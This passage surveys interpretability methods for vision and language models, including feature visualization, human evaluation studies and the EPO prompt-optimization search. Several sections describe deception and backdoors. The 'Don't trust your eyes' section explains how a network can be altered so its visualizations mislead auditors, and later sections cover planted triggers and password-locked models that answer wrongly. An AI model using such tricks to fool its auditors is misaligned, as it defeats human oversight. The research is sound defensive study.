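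One can also keep the network and change the prior. Content that appears under several very different priors is more likely to come from the feature. Zhou and colleagues replaced their ImageNet diffusion model with one trained only on 70,000 faces. Average QualiCLIP fell from 0.58 to 0.48, but NRQM hardly changed, from 6.78 to 6.74. They compared only image quality, while this check requires testing whether people would infer the same concept from the images. Their results suggest that an automatic quality score may not reveal a badly mismatched prior.

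Another experiment added a second push towards a fixed text description. As this push grew stronger, the pictures changed greatly, but the latent's activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7. A high activation therefore leaves much of the picture undetermined, which the prior can fill in.

VITAL avoids a generator partly because Görgün and colleagues consider it unclear which parts of a generated image come from the network under study. However, its reference images create the same uncertainty. When Görgün's team added 20 images from other categories to the reference set, CLIP's accuracy on the results fell from 66.6% to 47.3%, while ResNet50, the network under study, still assigned 99.9% of them to the intended category. The references had changed the images considerably, but this could not be detected from ResNet50's accuracy.

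A further test is to replace the network's trained weights with random ones. If the images still look good and seem to show a clear concept, their appearance is weak evidence of what the network learned. *Feature Accentuation* reports a version of this test with a photograph of a junco, a small bird. As the researchers randomized more layers, the changes stopped resembling the intended birds, and eventually the image stopped changing. This is encouraging, but the test would be more demanding for a diffusion prior, which could supply a convincing bird by itself. *Feature Accentuation* has no such generator. The researchers conclude that their explanations come exclusively from the model under study. That claim is too strong for the finished image, most of which comes from the photograph, but it is more plausible for the changes.

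### The case for a strong prior

Zhou and colleagues argue that natural images are the right reference because people can understand them and because the model under study was built to represent them. In their account, explaining a feature means showing how it changes the distribution of natural images. If photographs that activate a neuron usually include branches, then branches belong in the explanation even if they don't affect the neuron's activation.

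This is useful for someone who wants to know which ordinary photographs will activate the neuron, but not for someone who wants to know how it will respond when the bird is in flight. That depends on whether the branch itself matters, which is harder to see with a strong prior. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their prior may also miss unnatural evidence that the model uses.

The defence also requires the prior to be accurate for the images in question. Dataset examples show what activates a feature in real photographs without introducing a generator's errors. A generator is most useful for activation levels that the dataset rarely or never reaches, but there are then few real photographs to check its images against.

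## What people learn from optimized images and from natural ones

Dataset examples are the most natural images a researcher can use to explain a feature, but optimized images usually activate it more strongly. Researchers spent years making optimized images look better before anyone measured how well either kind helps people predict what a network will do. Dataset examples have mostly helped more, though they can also mislead people.

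### Choosing between two photographs

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested channels from Inception V1, a classifier trained on ImageNet. In each trial, a participant saw nine reference images that strongly activate a channel and nine that activate it very little. The references were either all photographs or all synthetic images made with the Fourier method described earlier. The participant then saw two new photographs, one that activates the channel strongly and one that activates it very little, and guessed which was which.

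In the first experiment, the ten participants chose correctly 92% of the time with photographs and 82% with synthetic images, so they made more than twice as many mistakes with synthetic images. Their correct answers were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. With no references, they were close to the 50% expected from guessing. In a second experiment, with 23 participants, the gap was larger (91% against 72%). People who knew about image networks did no better than people who didn't, and choosing channels known for clear visualizations made little difference.

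One objection is that photographs had an unfair advantage because participants were also choosing between two photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want explanations of how a network treats natural inputs. That is reasonable, but it means the result applies only to that purpose. Someone who wants to predict a network's response to an unusual input might learn more from the synthetic images.

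### Covering part of a photograph

The usual argument for optimized images is that they separate what causes an activation from what merely appears alongside it. Asking participants to choose between two unrelated photographs hardly tests this, because someone who wrongly thinks a bird detector responds to branches may still correctly choose the photograph of a bird on a branch.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) designed a more direct test in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a photograph that strongly activates a channel and made two copies, each with a square of 90 by 90 pixels covered. In one copy the square was where it reduced the activation most, and in the other where it reduced it least. Participants had to choose the copy with the higher activation. Each of five groups of 50 people saw a different kind of reference:

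- With no references, people were right 60% of the time.
- With synthetic images, they were right about 67% of the time.
- With photographs, a mixture of both kinds, or photographs blurred everywhere except the most important patch, they were right 66% to 67% of the time.

A participant who knew nothing about the channel could score 63% by always choosing the copy in which the main object is still visible. Two of the researchers also took the test and scored only one to six percentage points higher than the other participants. So neither kind of image helped much, and the synthetic images were not especially good at revealing causes. The test is fairly coarse, however, because a large square can cover both the cause and something next to it. People also tended to do worse on trials in which the two copies had similar activations.

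A better visualization method might change the result. The thesis *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a similar test of MACO, the method that fixes the magnitude of every wave. The test used 174 participants and three networks, and both the network and the type of visualization affected how often people chose correctly.

### More networks and weaker activations

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) reports the two-photograph test on nine more networks, with more than 1,900 participants and about 84 channels or neurons from each network. Photographs helped people more than synthetic images did for every network, and people scored about 80% with them. One network had been trained to resist small adversarial changes to its input, which should make optimized images less noisy. People did much better with its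 synthetic images than with the ordinary version's, but photographs still helped them far more.

The researchers then made the task slightly harder for two networks. They replaced the strongest and weakest photographs among the choices with less extreme ones, starting at the 99th percentile of activation, and kept the same references. Accuracy fell almost to chance with synthetic images and also fell sharply with photographs. A photograph at the 99th percentile still activates a channel more strongly than 99% of the others, so the high scores in the original task show that people understood only the most extreme cases.

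Text features can change in a similar way as activation falls. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a latent whose strongest examples concern nuclear weapons, while weaker ones concern international conflict more broadly. For another latent, the strongest examples are about the Space Shuttle, but only some of the weaker ones are about spacecraft. Someone who read only the top examples would name both latents too narrowly.

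With dataset examples, a researcher can easily check inputs from every level of activation. *Feature Visualization* counts this as a big advantage, since optimization usually gives only the extremes.

### What the choice task measures

Participants can succeed in the two-photograph task without understanding the feature. For example, if the weakly activating references show corn and so does one of the two choices, a participant can rule out that choice and pick the other.

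Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*. They replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of each feature's ranking, which reveal very little about the feature. People still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer. ResNet-50 had scored higher than the transformer in the nine-network study, 83% against 80%, but the transformer's score was further above its new baseline, by roughly 27 points against 23.

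This probably doesn't explain why photographs did better than synthetic images. In one condition, Borowski's team showed participants a single strongly activating reference and no weak ones, so they had nothing to rule out. Photographs still did better, at 73% against 64% for synthetic images.

Colin and colleagues propose two other tasks. In one, people click where a feature is active in a new photograph, and in the other, they describe the feature in their own words. Every participant saw a synthetic image, nine photographs and maps of where the feature was active in them, so the study can't show which kind of image helped. Of the six networks, participants were most confident about the features of DINOv2, but they did worst on it in the clicking task and agreed least in their descriptions, which is a reason to distrust people's confidence.

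Other recent studies compare optimized images mainly with one another. Görgün and colleagues asked 58 people to judge VITAL's images, which match the statistics of real images. For neurons inside the network, people rated how well the images reflected the photographs that most activate the neuron. Because the photographs were the standard, these ratings can't show whether an optimized image reveals something the photographs miss. *Feature Accentuation* reported a small lead over dataset examples, but its images begin as photographs.

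Most of these experiments also tested single channels or neurons. *Local vs distributed representations* (2024), which had 560 participants, found that people understand features spread sparsely across many neurons more easily than single neurons, especially in the deepest layers. Part of the poor performance in the harder tests may come from testing single units. It is less clear whether photographs have the same advantage over optimized images for distributed features.

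### Altering a network to show any picture

Optimized images can also misrepresent a network in ways no viewer could notice. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) altered networks so that their visualizations were unrelated to how the networks process photographs.

Their first method adds a small circuit to the end of Inception V1. Let $F$ be the activation of the existing output for feathers and $D$ that of the output for donuts. A separate classifier gives $E = 1$ for a photograph and $E = 0$ for an image produced during feature visualization, including the noise at the start. With a very large constant $k$, the circuit amounts to

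$$A = \max(0,\, D - kE) + \max(0,\, F - k(1-E)).$$

For a photograph, $E = 1$, so the first term is zero and $A = F$. The new output then responds to feathers as the old one did. During a search, $E = 0$, so the second term is zero and $A = D$, and gradient ascent on $A$ produces an image of a donut. The classifier distinguished the two kinds of input 99.49% of the time. Altering every output this way lowered the network's ImageNet accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a small change, the researchers could make the visualizations show the Mona Lisa.

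The second method needs no classifier and relies on optimized images usually producing much higher activations than photographs do. The researchers added a term to each of 512 channels in a layer of ResNet-50, which left the network's accuracy unchanged. The term is zero for photographs but grows once the activation goes well beyond their range, steering every search towards nearly the same picture.

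Both methods depend on a difference between optimized images and photographs, so a search restricted to realistic images with ordinary activations might avoid them, though it would sacrifice strength. Both also require someone to alter the network deliberately, so they matter mainly when an outside auditor examines a model that its developer wants to disguise. Geirhos and colleagues note that dataset examples can also be manipulated, so switching to photographs would not fully protect the auditor.

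### Different paths through an ordinary network

The same paper also tests whether an unaltered Inception V1 processes optimized images as it does photographs. For each layer, the researchers correlated the activations from an image optimized for a category with those from photographs of that category. Let $r_v$ be this correlation, $r_s$ the correlation between photographs of the same category, and $r_d$ the correlation between photographs of different ones. The similarity score is

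$$\frac{r_v - r_d}{r_s - r_d}.$$

A score of 1 means a visualization of a cat resembles cat photographs as much as they resemble one another. A score of 0 means it resembles them no more than a photograph of a pizza does. The average score stayed near 0 through roughly the first two-thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third.

Geirhos's team concludes that feature visualization doesn't explain how networks process natural images. This is a little too strong, because the correlation includes every channel in a layer, and many channels are irrelevant to the category. For example, photographs of aeroplanes often include blue sky, so a picture of an aeroplane without sky would be less similar to them even if the sky didn't affect the output. But scores are also low in layers thought to detect parts of objects, where a good picture of a cat should resemble photographs of cats.

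The score also depends on how natural the optimized images are. Accentuated photographs did much better than ordinary visualizations in the similar test in the previous section. The mismatch is therefore a problem with particular kinds of optimized image, and researchers can measure it for each new method.

### What the theorem assumes

Geirhos's team also proves that, without further knowledge of the network, knowing a feature's extremes isn't enough to guarantee good predictions of its other activations. The theorem assumes that a person knows exactly which inputs produce the highest and lowest activations, knows both activations, and must predict the activation for any other input. Always guessing the midpoint between the two activations gives an error of at most half the range. For neural networks in general, no other method can guarantee a smaller error.

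A much simpler case shows why. Take two features of an image with two pixels, each between 0 and 1:

$$a_1 = 0.9x_1 + 0.1x_2, \qquad a_2 = 0.1x_1 + 0.9x_2.$$

Both features reach their maximum, 1, when both pixels are 1, and their minimum, 0, when both are 0, so their visualizations are identical. But when only the first pixel is on, the first feature's activation is 0.9 and the second's is 0.1, so the extremes don't show how much each pixel contributes.

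The theorem concerns the worst case over all possible inputs, including static, and assumes that the person sees only the two extremes. It doesn't imply that predictions about ordinary photographs will usually be bad, and people's 82% accuracy with synthetic images shows that they can be quite good. Under the stronger assumption that the activation changes slowly enough as the input changes, the extremes can be enough to tell which of them a new input's activation is closer to. A person who sees only a feature's strongest and weakest photographs, rather than synthetic images, has the same problem.

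### One neuron with several apparent meanings

Dataset examples also depend on the dataset. A different one might show the bird and the branch in separate images, but it could also suggest an entirely different meaning.

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through BERT and looked at the sentences that most activated neurons in its final layer. For neuron 221, the top sentences from a collection of Quora questions asked about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia described historical events and began with a date. In those from novels, characters took things out of pockets and briefcases. Anyone who had used only one of these collections would have found a clear pattern and probably explained it wrongly.

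Neuron 221 wasn't unusual. Two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether they were top examples or random selections. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top examples for neurons and 14% of the random sets. But neurons averaged 2.5 different patterns across the four collections, and random directions in activation space looked meaningful about as often as neurons did (82%).

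Part of the explanation is that each collection occupies its own region of BERT's activation space, and sentences close together in that space tend to be similar. The sentences that rank highest along almost any direction lie near one edge of their collection's region. They are often close together, so they share a theme even if the direction doesn't represent that theme anywhere else.

The researchers also checked whether individual words became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation rose. In the novels, 27% of word-neuron pairs showed such a trend. Only about 6% showed the same trend in both the novels and the question-answering passages from Wikipedia, so most patterns found in one collection don't carry over to the other.

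Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing an explanation on several collections of sentences. Merging the collections could hide differences between them. In 62% of the comparisons between two collections, the activation ranges of the top ten sentences didn't overlap, so a merged list of top examples would often show the pattern from only one collection.

The experiment used neurons, which may have less consistent meanings than latents. Researchers now often ask a language model to explain a latent from its dataset examples, then score how well the explanation predicts other activations. But *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that such scores don't distinguish trained language models from ones with random weights. As with BERT's random directions, a convincing explanation of a latent doesn't show that the model learned anything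 meaningful.

### Triggers missing from the collection

A collection also can't show an input that it doesn't contain, which is a serious limitation for someone looking for rare failures.

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) built a test of this problem in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* by training a classifier to make 12 specific mistakes, each caused by a trigger. For example, a small smiley-face patch made it label almost any image a bullfrog, and a fork in a photograph sometimes made it label the image a cicada. Clean photographs from a dataset would never reveal the smiley-face trigger, but they could in principle reveal the fork trigger if the dataset included suitable photographs of forks.

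The researchers used nine methods to construct images that might reveal the triggers, then asked 1,000 people to pick each trigger from eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. No single method helped people choose correctly more than half the time on average, and none worked for triggers that changed the style of the whole image. Fourier feature visualization was among the worst methods. Optimizing patches through an image generator was among the best, which suggests that a learned prior can help even when the target is an unusual input.

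So optimization can find triggers that a collection lacks, but it is far from reliable. Real failures may be harder to find than planted ones, because planting a trigger usually creates an especially strong association.

### Which images to use for which question

Dataset examples are better evidence of which ordinary photographs activate a feature, provided that they cover a range of activations and come from more than one collection. Optimized images are more useful for finding inputs that no collection contains. People did poorly at predicting from either kind of image how changing a detail would affect the activation, so a researcher who wants to know whether a detail causes the activation can change it and measure the activation again.

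*Feature Visualization* uses optimized images to work out what a channel detects and dataset photographs to check the explanation. One optimized image showed eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the channel detects the tops of dogs' heads. When the researchers also rewarded the search for variety, some images had no eyes and one had upward curves, so the channel seemed to respond mostly to fur. The dataset photographs supported this, and they included a spoon with a colour and texture like dog fur.

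Geirhos's team likewise recommends using optimized images to explore, not to confirm, and always alongside other evidence. Showing people both kinds of image isn't enough, since people in the test with covered photographs did no better with mixed references than with either kind alone. In the trigger experiment, people did best when they saw images from all nine methods, but the improvement over the best single method wasn't statistically significant.

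One of those nine methods combines the two kinds of image more usefully. It optimizes synthetic patches that cause a mistake, searches a collection for natural patches that produce similar activations, and keeps the ones that best fool the classifier. The results are real images that people can recognize and describe. This method was among the most successful, although it can return only patches that the collection contains.

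## Optimizing text for an internal feature under a fluency penalty

For years, researchers had no good way to optimize text for an internal feature of a large language model. Searches that swap whole tokens worked better than the Gumbel-softmax method, but researchers had mostly used them to attack chat models. In January 2024, Thompson and colleagues introduced Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), which adapts one of these searches to internal features and penalizes improbable text. Later work uses EPO as a baseline, and some newer searches find stronger prompts.

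For a prompt $t$, EPO maximizes

$$L_\lambda(t) = f(t) - \lambda H(t),$$

where $f(t)$ is the strength and $H(t)$ is the cross-entropy in nats per token. The target can be a neuron, a direction in activation space or an output score, as long as it has a gradient. In these experiments, Pythia-12B was both the model under study and the model that computed the cross-entropy. A different model can compute it if both divide text into the same tokens, and Thompson and colleagues found that larger ones led to prompts that were easier to understand.

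### How a gradient proposes a swap

A language model begins by looking up each token's embedding in a table. Multiplying the table by a *one-hot vector*, which has a 1 for the token in the prompt and a 0 for every other token in the vocabulary, gives the same result. Unlike the lookup, the multiplication has a gradient, so backpropagation can give a slope for every entry in the vector, including those for tokens that aren't in the prompt.

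Let $g_{i,v}$ be the slope for token $v$ at position $i$. Replacing token $a$ with token $b$ lowers one entry from 1 to 0 and raises another from 0 to 1, so the estimated change in the objective is

$$g_{i,b} - g_{i,a}.$$

For example, if the slope is 0.2 for "cat" and 1.5 for "puppy", changing "cat" to "puppy" should raise the objective by about 1.3. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) used this estimate to find single-letter changes that make a classifier mislabel news stories. One forward pass and one backward pass give an estimate for every possible swap. With 12 positions and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, testing the swaps one by one would take about 600,000 forward passes.

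The estimate is rough because a slope describes a small change, while a swap replaces the whole token. *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) therefore used it only to shortlist swaps, then ran the model on each one and kept the best. It searched for words that, placed after a film review, would help a model judge whether the review was positive. The best words for the model RoBERTa were "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally", which gave 91.4% accuracy, compared with 85.2% for a prompt written by hand.

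Cardoso and colleagues later measured how much the gradient helps when the target is a latent. Among the 1,024 tokens the gradient ranked highest, those near the top were hardly more likely to raise the activation than those near the bottom, although the largest gains tended to come from the top. The gradient also undervalued some useful tokens, mostly punctuation and formatting. It therefore works fairly well for narrowing the vocabulary to a shortlist, but poorly for choosing from that shortlist.

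For some targets it may help even less. *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* (Williams, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) compares Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the search that EPO extends, with random swaps for finding the prompt behind a generated image. Both searches made most of their improvement in about the first 25 of 3,000 steps. GCG did better on the score that both were maximizing, but its prompts produced images no closer to the originals than the random-swap prompts did.

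### One run of EPO

EPO keeps eight prompts at a time, one for each of eight values of $\lambda$. With the published settings, a run goes like this:

1. Start with eight prompts of 12 random tokens each.
2. For each prompt, use the gradient to shortlist the 512 most promising tokens at every position.
3. Make 32 children of each prompt. Each child replaces the token at one random position with a random token from that position's shortlist.
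4. Run all 256 children through the model to get their actual strength and cross-entropy.
5. For each $\lambda$, keep the child with the highest $f - \lambda H$. The eight survivors are the prompts for the next round.
6. After every 30 rounds, pick a random $\lambda$ between 0.667 and 6, keep only the prompt that scores best under it, and discard the others.
7. Stop after 300 rounds.

The eight values of $\lambda$ range from 0.1 to 10, each about 1.9 times the one before. The survivor for each value is chosen from the same 256 children, so a child of the least fluent prompt can replace the most fluent one. One child can also survive under several values of $\lambda$. Thompson and colleagues tried requiring eight different survivors, and the results were substantially worse.

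In step 6, called a restart, the search continues from one of its own prompts rather than starting from scratch. The frontier gets much worse at first because only one prompt is left, but within ten rounds it is typically better at every level of fluency than before the restart.

With a single prompt and $\lambda = 0$, EPO becomes GCG. The cross-entropy then affects neither the shortlist nor the choice of survivor, and the search keeps the child with the highest strength.

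A full run scores 76,800 children and takes about 200 seconds on one graphics processor. But each prompt has 12 × 512 = 6,144 shortlisted swaps, and a round tests only 32 of them, so even an excellent swap may go untested for many rounds.

In the researchers' rough experience, a smaller shortlist made the search converge faster but on much less fluent prompts. They did not tune the settings systematically, and they warn that EPO doesn't produce fluent text at all when the settings are poor. Choices outside the objective therefore also affect the balance between strength and naturalness, as the number of steps does in image optimization.

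### The frontier for "dog"

The goal of one test was to find prompts that would make Pythia-12B predict the word "dog" next. A language model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, and then converts these scores into probabilities. Strength here is the logit of "dog" minus the highest logit of any other token. If this difference is $d$, "dog" is $e^d$ times as probable as that other token.

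Thompson and colleagues rejected any prompt that contained the letters "dog", because otherwise the search often just repeated the word. They ran EPO twice and published seven prompts. The penalty $H$ is the natural logarithm of the perplexity, and the last three columns give $f - \lambda H$.

| Perplexity | Cost $H$ | Strength $f$ | $\lambda = 10$ | $\lambda = 1$ | $\lambda = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
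| 72 | 4.28 | −1.58 | −44.4 | −5.86 | −2.01 |
| 91 | 4.51 | 0.97 | −44.1 | −3.54 | 0.52 |
| 94 | 4.54 | 1.13 | −44.3 | −3.41 | 0.68 |
| 208 | 5.34 | 3.24 | −50.1 | −2.10 | 2.71 |
| 341 | 5.83 | 3.59 | −54.7 | −2.24 | 3.01 |
| 6,718 | 8.81 | 4.57 | −83.6 | −4.24 | 3.69 |
| 18,840 | 9.84 | 4.62 | −93.8 | −5.22 | 3.64 |

With $\lambda = 10$, the winner is the prompt at perplexity 91, because 0.97 − 10 × 4.51 = −44.1 is the highest sum in its column. With $\lambda = 1$, the prompt at 208 wins with 3.24 − 5.34 = −2.10. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the prompt at 6,718 wins with 4.57 − 0.1 × 8.81 = 3.69. (EPO's own eight values include 0.1 and 10 but not 1. The nearest are 0.72 and 1.39.)

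The prompt at perplexity 91 is "animaux can range from those that can quickly startle your". The prompt at 72 is the same except that it ends in "a" instead of "your". With "a", "dog" is about a fifth as probable as the top token. Changing "a" to "your" raises the cross-entropy by 0.23 nats per token and makes "dog" the top token, 2.6 times as probable as the runner-up. The prompt at 208 is "canine not running is shown by 1. >The". The search could use "canine" because the ban covered only the letters of "dog". The prompt at 6,718 also begins with "canine" but includes fragments of computer code.

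Giving up fluency brings diminishing returns. Raising perplexity from 91 to 208 adds 0.8 nats per token and makes "dog" about ten times as probable relative to its closest competitor. Raising it further to 6,718 adds another 3.5 nats per token but increases that ratio only about fourfold.

A restart almost always returns the search to the fluent end of this list. A random $\lambda$ between 0.667 and 6 would keep one of the seven prompts with a perplexity between 91 and 208 more than 99% of the time. The search then has to get back to gibberish from a fairly readable prompt. This may help explain why, in the one run whose progress Thompson and colleagues plotted, most of the later improvement was in prompts with low cross-entropy.

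### How much activation remains in fluent prompts

Thompson and colleagues also ran EPO once on each of six neurons in different layers. For each neuron, the table compares the strongest prompt with a perplexity below 100 to the strongest prompt overall. L7.N1 means neuron 1 in layer 7.

| Neuron | Perplexity below 100 | No limit | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2.N0 | 2.59 | 6.71 | 39% |
| L7.N1 | 0.22 | 3.41 | 6% |
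| L12.N2 | 4.95 | 6.78 | 73% |
| L17.N3 | 3.03 | 3.62 | 84% |
| L22.N4 | 2.60 | 5.41 | 48% |
| L27.N5 | 3.02 | 4.59 | 66% |

The differences are large, which is one practical reason to trace a frontier instead of fixing $\lambda$ in advance. But the exact shares depend heavily on the perplexity cutoff. L7.N1 has another prompt with an activation of 1.98 at perplexity 112, which is still within one standard deviation of the average for the Pile. Raising the cutoff from 100 to 112 would increase the neuron's share from 6% to 58%. Luck in the search also accounts for some of the variation, since there was only one run per neuron.

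Even a fluent prompt can be hard to interpret because not every word in it matters. For L12.N2, the best prompt below 100 includes the phrase "has not escaped entirely", but a reader can't tell which words the neuron responds to. To find out, Thompson and colleagues tried 32 replacements for each token. A token contributes to the activation if some replacement greatly lowers it, and the exact token matters if every replacement does. In the examples they show, the layer 2 neuron depended on tokens near the end of the prompt, while the neurons in layers 12 and 17 also depended on earlier ones.

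Some tokens in optimized text may only fill space. *Evil twins are not that evil* finds that a small but consistent share of the tokens in machine-generated prompts can be removed without weakening the prompts' effect, probably because the searches fix the number of tokens. EPO, as first published, also uses a fixed length, of 12 tokens.

### The "example" neuron

The most detailed case is L10.N5, a neuron in layer 10 of Pythia-12B, which Thompson and colleagues targeted with the 60 runs mentioned earlier. Its high activations come from phrases that introduce an example, including ordinary ones such as "for example", "i.e.", "eg" and "so if", and the Spanish "ejemplo". One fairly natural prompt, "Use this to program to a specific frequency, so for example", has an activation of 7.34 and a cross-entropy of 3.48, slightly below the Pile's average.

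The search also found that the neuron responds to inputs people would be unlikely to look for, including misspellings ("Exsample", "exmaple") and stacked phrases ("ie for example", "for EX'd example"). A scan would have to cover a lot of text to find the misspellings, and might never find some of the stacked phrases. Thompson and colleagues think the neuron detects several phrases and responds more when more of them are present.

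That explanation is plausible, but the published prompts don't establish it, because they differ in many other ways. One prompt with stacked phrases has an activation of 6.71, lower than the 7.34 for the ordinary prompt above. A better test would add and remove one phrase at a time while keeping the rest of the prompt fixed.

The researchers compared EPO's prompts with the 64 strongest examples from 500 million tokens of the Pile. At a cross-entropy of 4, which is ordinary for passages of this length, the prompts had activations 1 to 1.5 units higher than the real text. The advantage of optimization therefore extended beyond gibberish, but the highest activation, 10.16, came from an unnatural prompt with a cross-entropy of 8.16.

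This result pools all 60 runs, whose highest activations ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. Nearly every prompt that activated the neuron above 5 contained a phrase related to examples, but below 5 the neuron also responded to many unrelated prompts. Someone who did only the run that peaked at 2.4 could easily have missed what the neuron mainly detects at high activations.

Finding a prompt that strongly activates a neuron doesn't always help explain what the neuron responds to. For L3.N1000, a neuron in layer 3, EPO found prompts with higher activations than the best dataset example, which reached 4.6. The prompts included words such as "modules" and "subsystem", list markers such as "1:", and the word "depending". The researchers could not find what these have in common, even at the highest activations.

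### EPO compared with a scan of real text

The researchers chose the neuron L10.N5 for close study. Their comparison of EPO with a scan of the Pile, mentioned earlier, was broader and targeted directions in the *residual stream*, the vector of 5,120 numbers that each layer of Pythia-12B reads from and adds to. At each of seven layers, they picked 50 random directions and looked for prompts that push the vector as far as possible along each one. As a baseline, they also tried 1,024 prompts of random tokens.

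Some directions are much easier to reach than others, so they converted each result $a$ to a standard score,

$$z = \frac{a - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation for the random prompts in the same direction. A result with $z = 7.5$ is 7.5 standard deviations above a typical random prompt. If the scores followed a bell curve, finding such a prompt by random sampling would take trillions of attempts.

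EPO scored higher than the scan when there was no limit on cross-entropy, but the scan scored slightly higher when EPO's prompts had to stay below 6, with heavy overlap between the two sets of scores. The researchers did not apply the limit to the real text because they considered it natural by definition. Since 6 is about two standard deviations above the Pile's average, the limit would exclude only about 2% of ordinary passages if cross-entropy followed a bell curve. But the passages that score highest on a random direction may be odder than most, so applying the limit to them could have changed which method scored higher.

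The experiment also shows how much weaker fluent prompts are on average. Among prompts that scored within three of these standard deviations of the strongest one found, the most fluent had cross-entropies distributed much like the Pile's. A researcher who wanted ordinary-looking text would therefore have had to accept a score up to three standard deviations lower.

Random directions may not be the best test, because they may not correspond to anything the model uses. *evolutionary prompt optimization for sae feature*, a post about experiments from 2024, applied a modified EPO to SAE latents, which are more likely to. The first attempt on a GPT-2 Small latent for text about legalization produced a prompt that activated it more strongly than any example in the comparison collection. That collection contained only about 3 million tokens, so this is weaker evidence than the 500-million-token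 comparison for L10.N5.

The same experiments revealed a flaw in the fluency penalty. In the language model Gemma 1 2B, the optimized prompts kept starting with word fragments such as "increa" and "secon". The model assigned these fragments high probability at the start of a text, so the penalty favored them. The researchers fixed this by putting the standard opening of a chat message before every prompt.

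The choice between the two approaches also depends on how many features someone wants to study. One scan can record the strongest examples for thousands of features at once, whereas EPO needs separate runs for each. At 200 seconds a run, 60 runs for each of 1,000 neurons would take one GPU about 139 days. EPO makes more sense for a handful of features, or for a newly found direction that has no scan yet.

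### Why swapping one token at a time gets stuck

EPO often stops at a *local optimum*, a prompt that no single swap improves even though much better prompts exist. Thompson and colleagues say this is especially common when an important word consists of two tokens.

Suppose a neuron responds to "flamingo", which the model reads as "flam" followed by "ingo". With made-up but realistic numbers, the possible changes to a prompt might look like this:

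| Change | Activation | Cross-entropy | $\lambda = 1$ | $\lambda = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 4.0 | −2.0 | 1.60 |
| Add "flam" only | 2 | 5.0 | −3.0 | 1.50 |
| Add "ingo" only | 2 | 5.2 | −3.2 | 1.48 |
| Add both | 5 | 4.1 | 0.9 | 4.59 |

Adding both tokens scores far better than adding neither under either penalty. But EPO changes one token at a time, and adding only half of the word makes the text less fluent without activating the neuron. With $\lambda = 1$, this lowers the prompt's score by 1, and some other child will probably score higher. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the score drops by only 0.1, so the prompt is more likely to survive until EPO adds the other half. The finished prompt can then score highest under the larger $\lambda$ too. Keeping several values of $\lambda$ therefore helps the search, besides giving the researcher a choice of prompts.

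Testing pairs of swaps directly would take too much computation. A 12-token prompt has 11 pairs of neighbouring positions, and with 512 shortlisted tokens at each position there are about 2.9 million possible pairs of swaps. "ingo" might not even make the shortlist, since the gradient estimates the effect of adding it to the current prompt, which lacks "flam".

A search can fail even without a fluency penalty. Graham and colleagues trained models to answer science questions wrongly whenever the prompt contained a password. They then searched for prompts that produced wrong answers, using EPO, which has a fluency penalty, and GCG, which doesn't. When the password was the single token "flower", it appeared in 5.1% of EPO's prompts and 2.5% of GCG's. When it was "blooming flower" or the three-token "lovely blooming flower", neither method recovered it. They point out that the search gets no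 reward until the whole password is present.

The starting point also matters. Cardoso and colleagues ran GCG on 50 mostly difficult latents, starting from either random tokens or text written by a language model. Starting from the written text led to a higher activation in 62% of cases. EPO's published experiments all started from random tokens, so some of its weaker runs might have done better with a different start.

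Later searches address these problems by making larger changes, such as inserting and deleting tokens or having a language model rewrite part of the prompt. Others start from better text. *Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty* (Kalikman, Sukup and colleagues, 2026) starts with a real sentence and keeps 50 candidates at a time, including some randomly chosen ones that don't score best.

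## Whether fluent prompts explain a feature better

EPO gives a researcher prompts at several levels of fluency, but it is unclear which are more useful for working out what a feature detects. Graham and colleagues, who built the ContextBench benchmark, think fluent prompts are more revealing. Cardoso and colleagues, who developed ADAPT, see less need for fluency when the target is a latent. Both groups compared EPO with GCG, the same kind of search without a fluency penalty, and got opposite results.

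### Fluent prompts for 205 latents

Graham and colleagues chose 205 latents by hand from published sparse autoencoders for two language models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, aiming for variety in how often a latent is active, how many different words activate it, and whether it responds to a single token or a whole passage. They ran EPO three times per latent, starting from random web text, with prompts of 36 tokens. A prompt's score is its highest activation at any token divided by that of the latent's strongest dataset example, so a score above 1 means the prompt activates the latent more strongly than that example does. They counted only prompts between 3 and 9 nats per token.

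They also built two variants of EPO that can change many tokens at once, since single swaps often get stuck:

- EPO-Assist shows the current prompts, ranked by activation, to GPT-4o every 50 rounds. GPT-4o writes grammatical paraphrases of the best ones and tries out different guesses about what the latent detects. EPO then continues from the new prompts.
- EPO-Inpainting works on the prompt every 15 rounds. It keeps the quarter of the tokens with the highest activation and keeps each remaining token with a probability of 25%. LLaDA, a language model that can fill gaps using the text on both sides, rewrites the rest. In a 36-token prompt, that is about 20 tokens.

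Plain EPO found a stronger prompt than GCG for 92.4% of latents and beat the dataset examples for 95.1%. EPO-Inpainting beat plain EPO for 60.0%, with a 95% confidence interval of 50.5% to 69.6%. EPO-Assist did so for 57.0%, but its interval includes 50%. These percentages probably don't describe all 205 latents, because an appendix table with nearly identical figures covers only the 102 Gemma latents.

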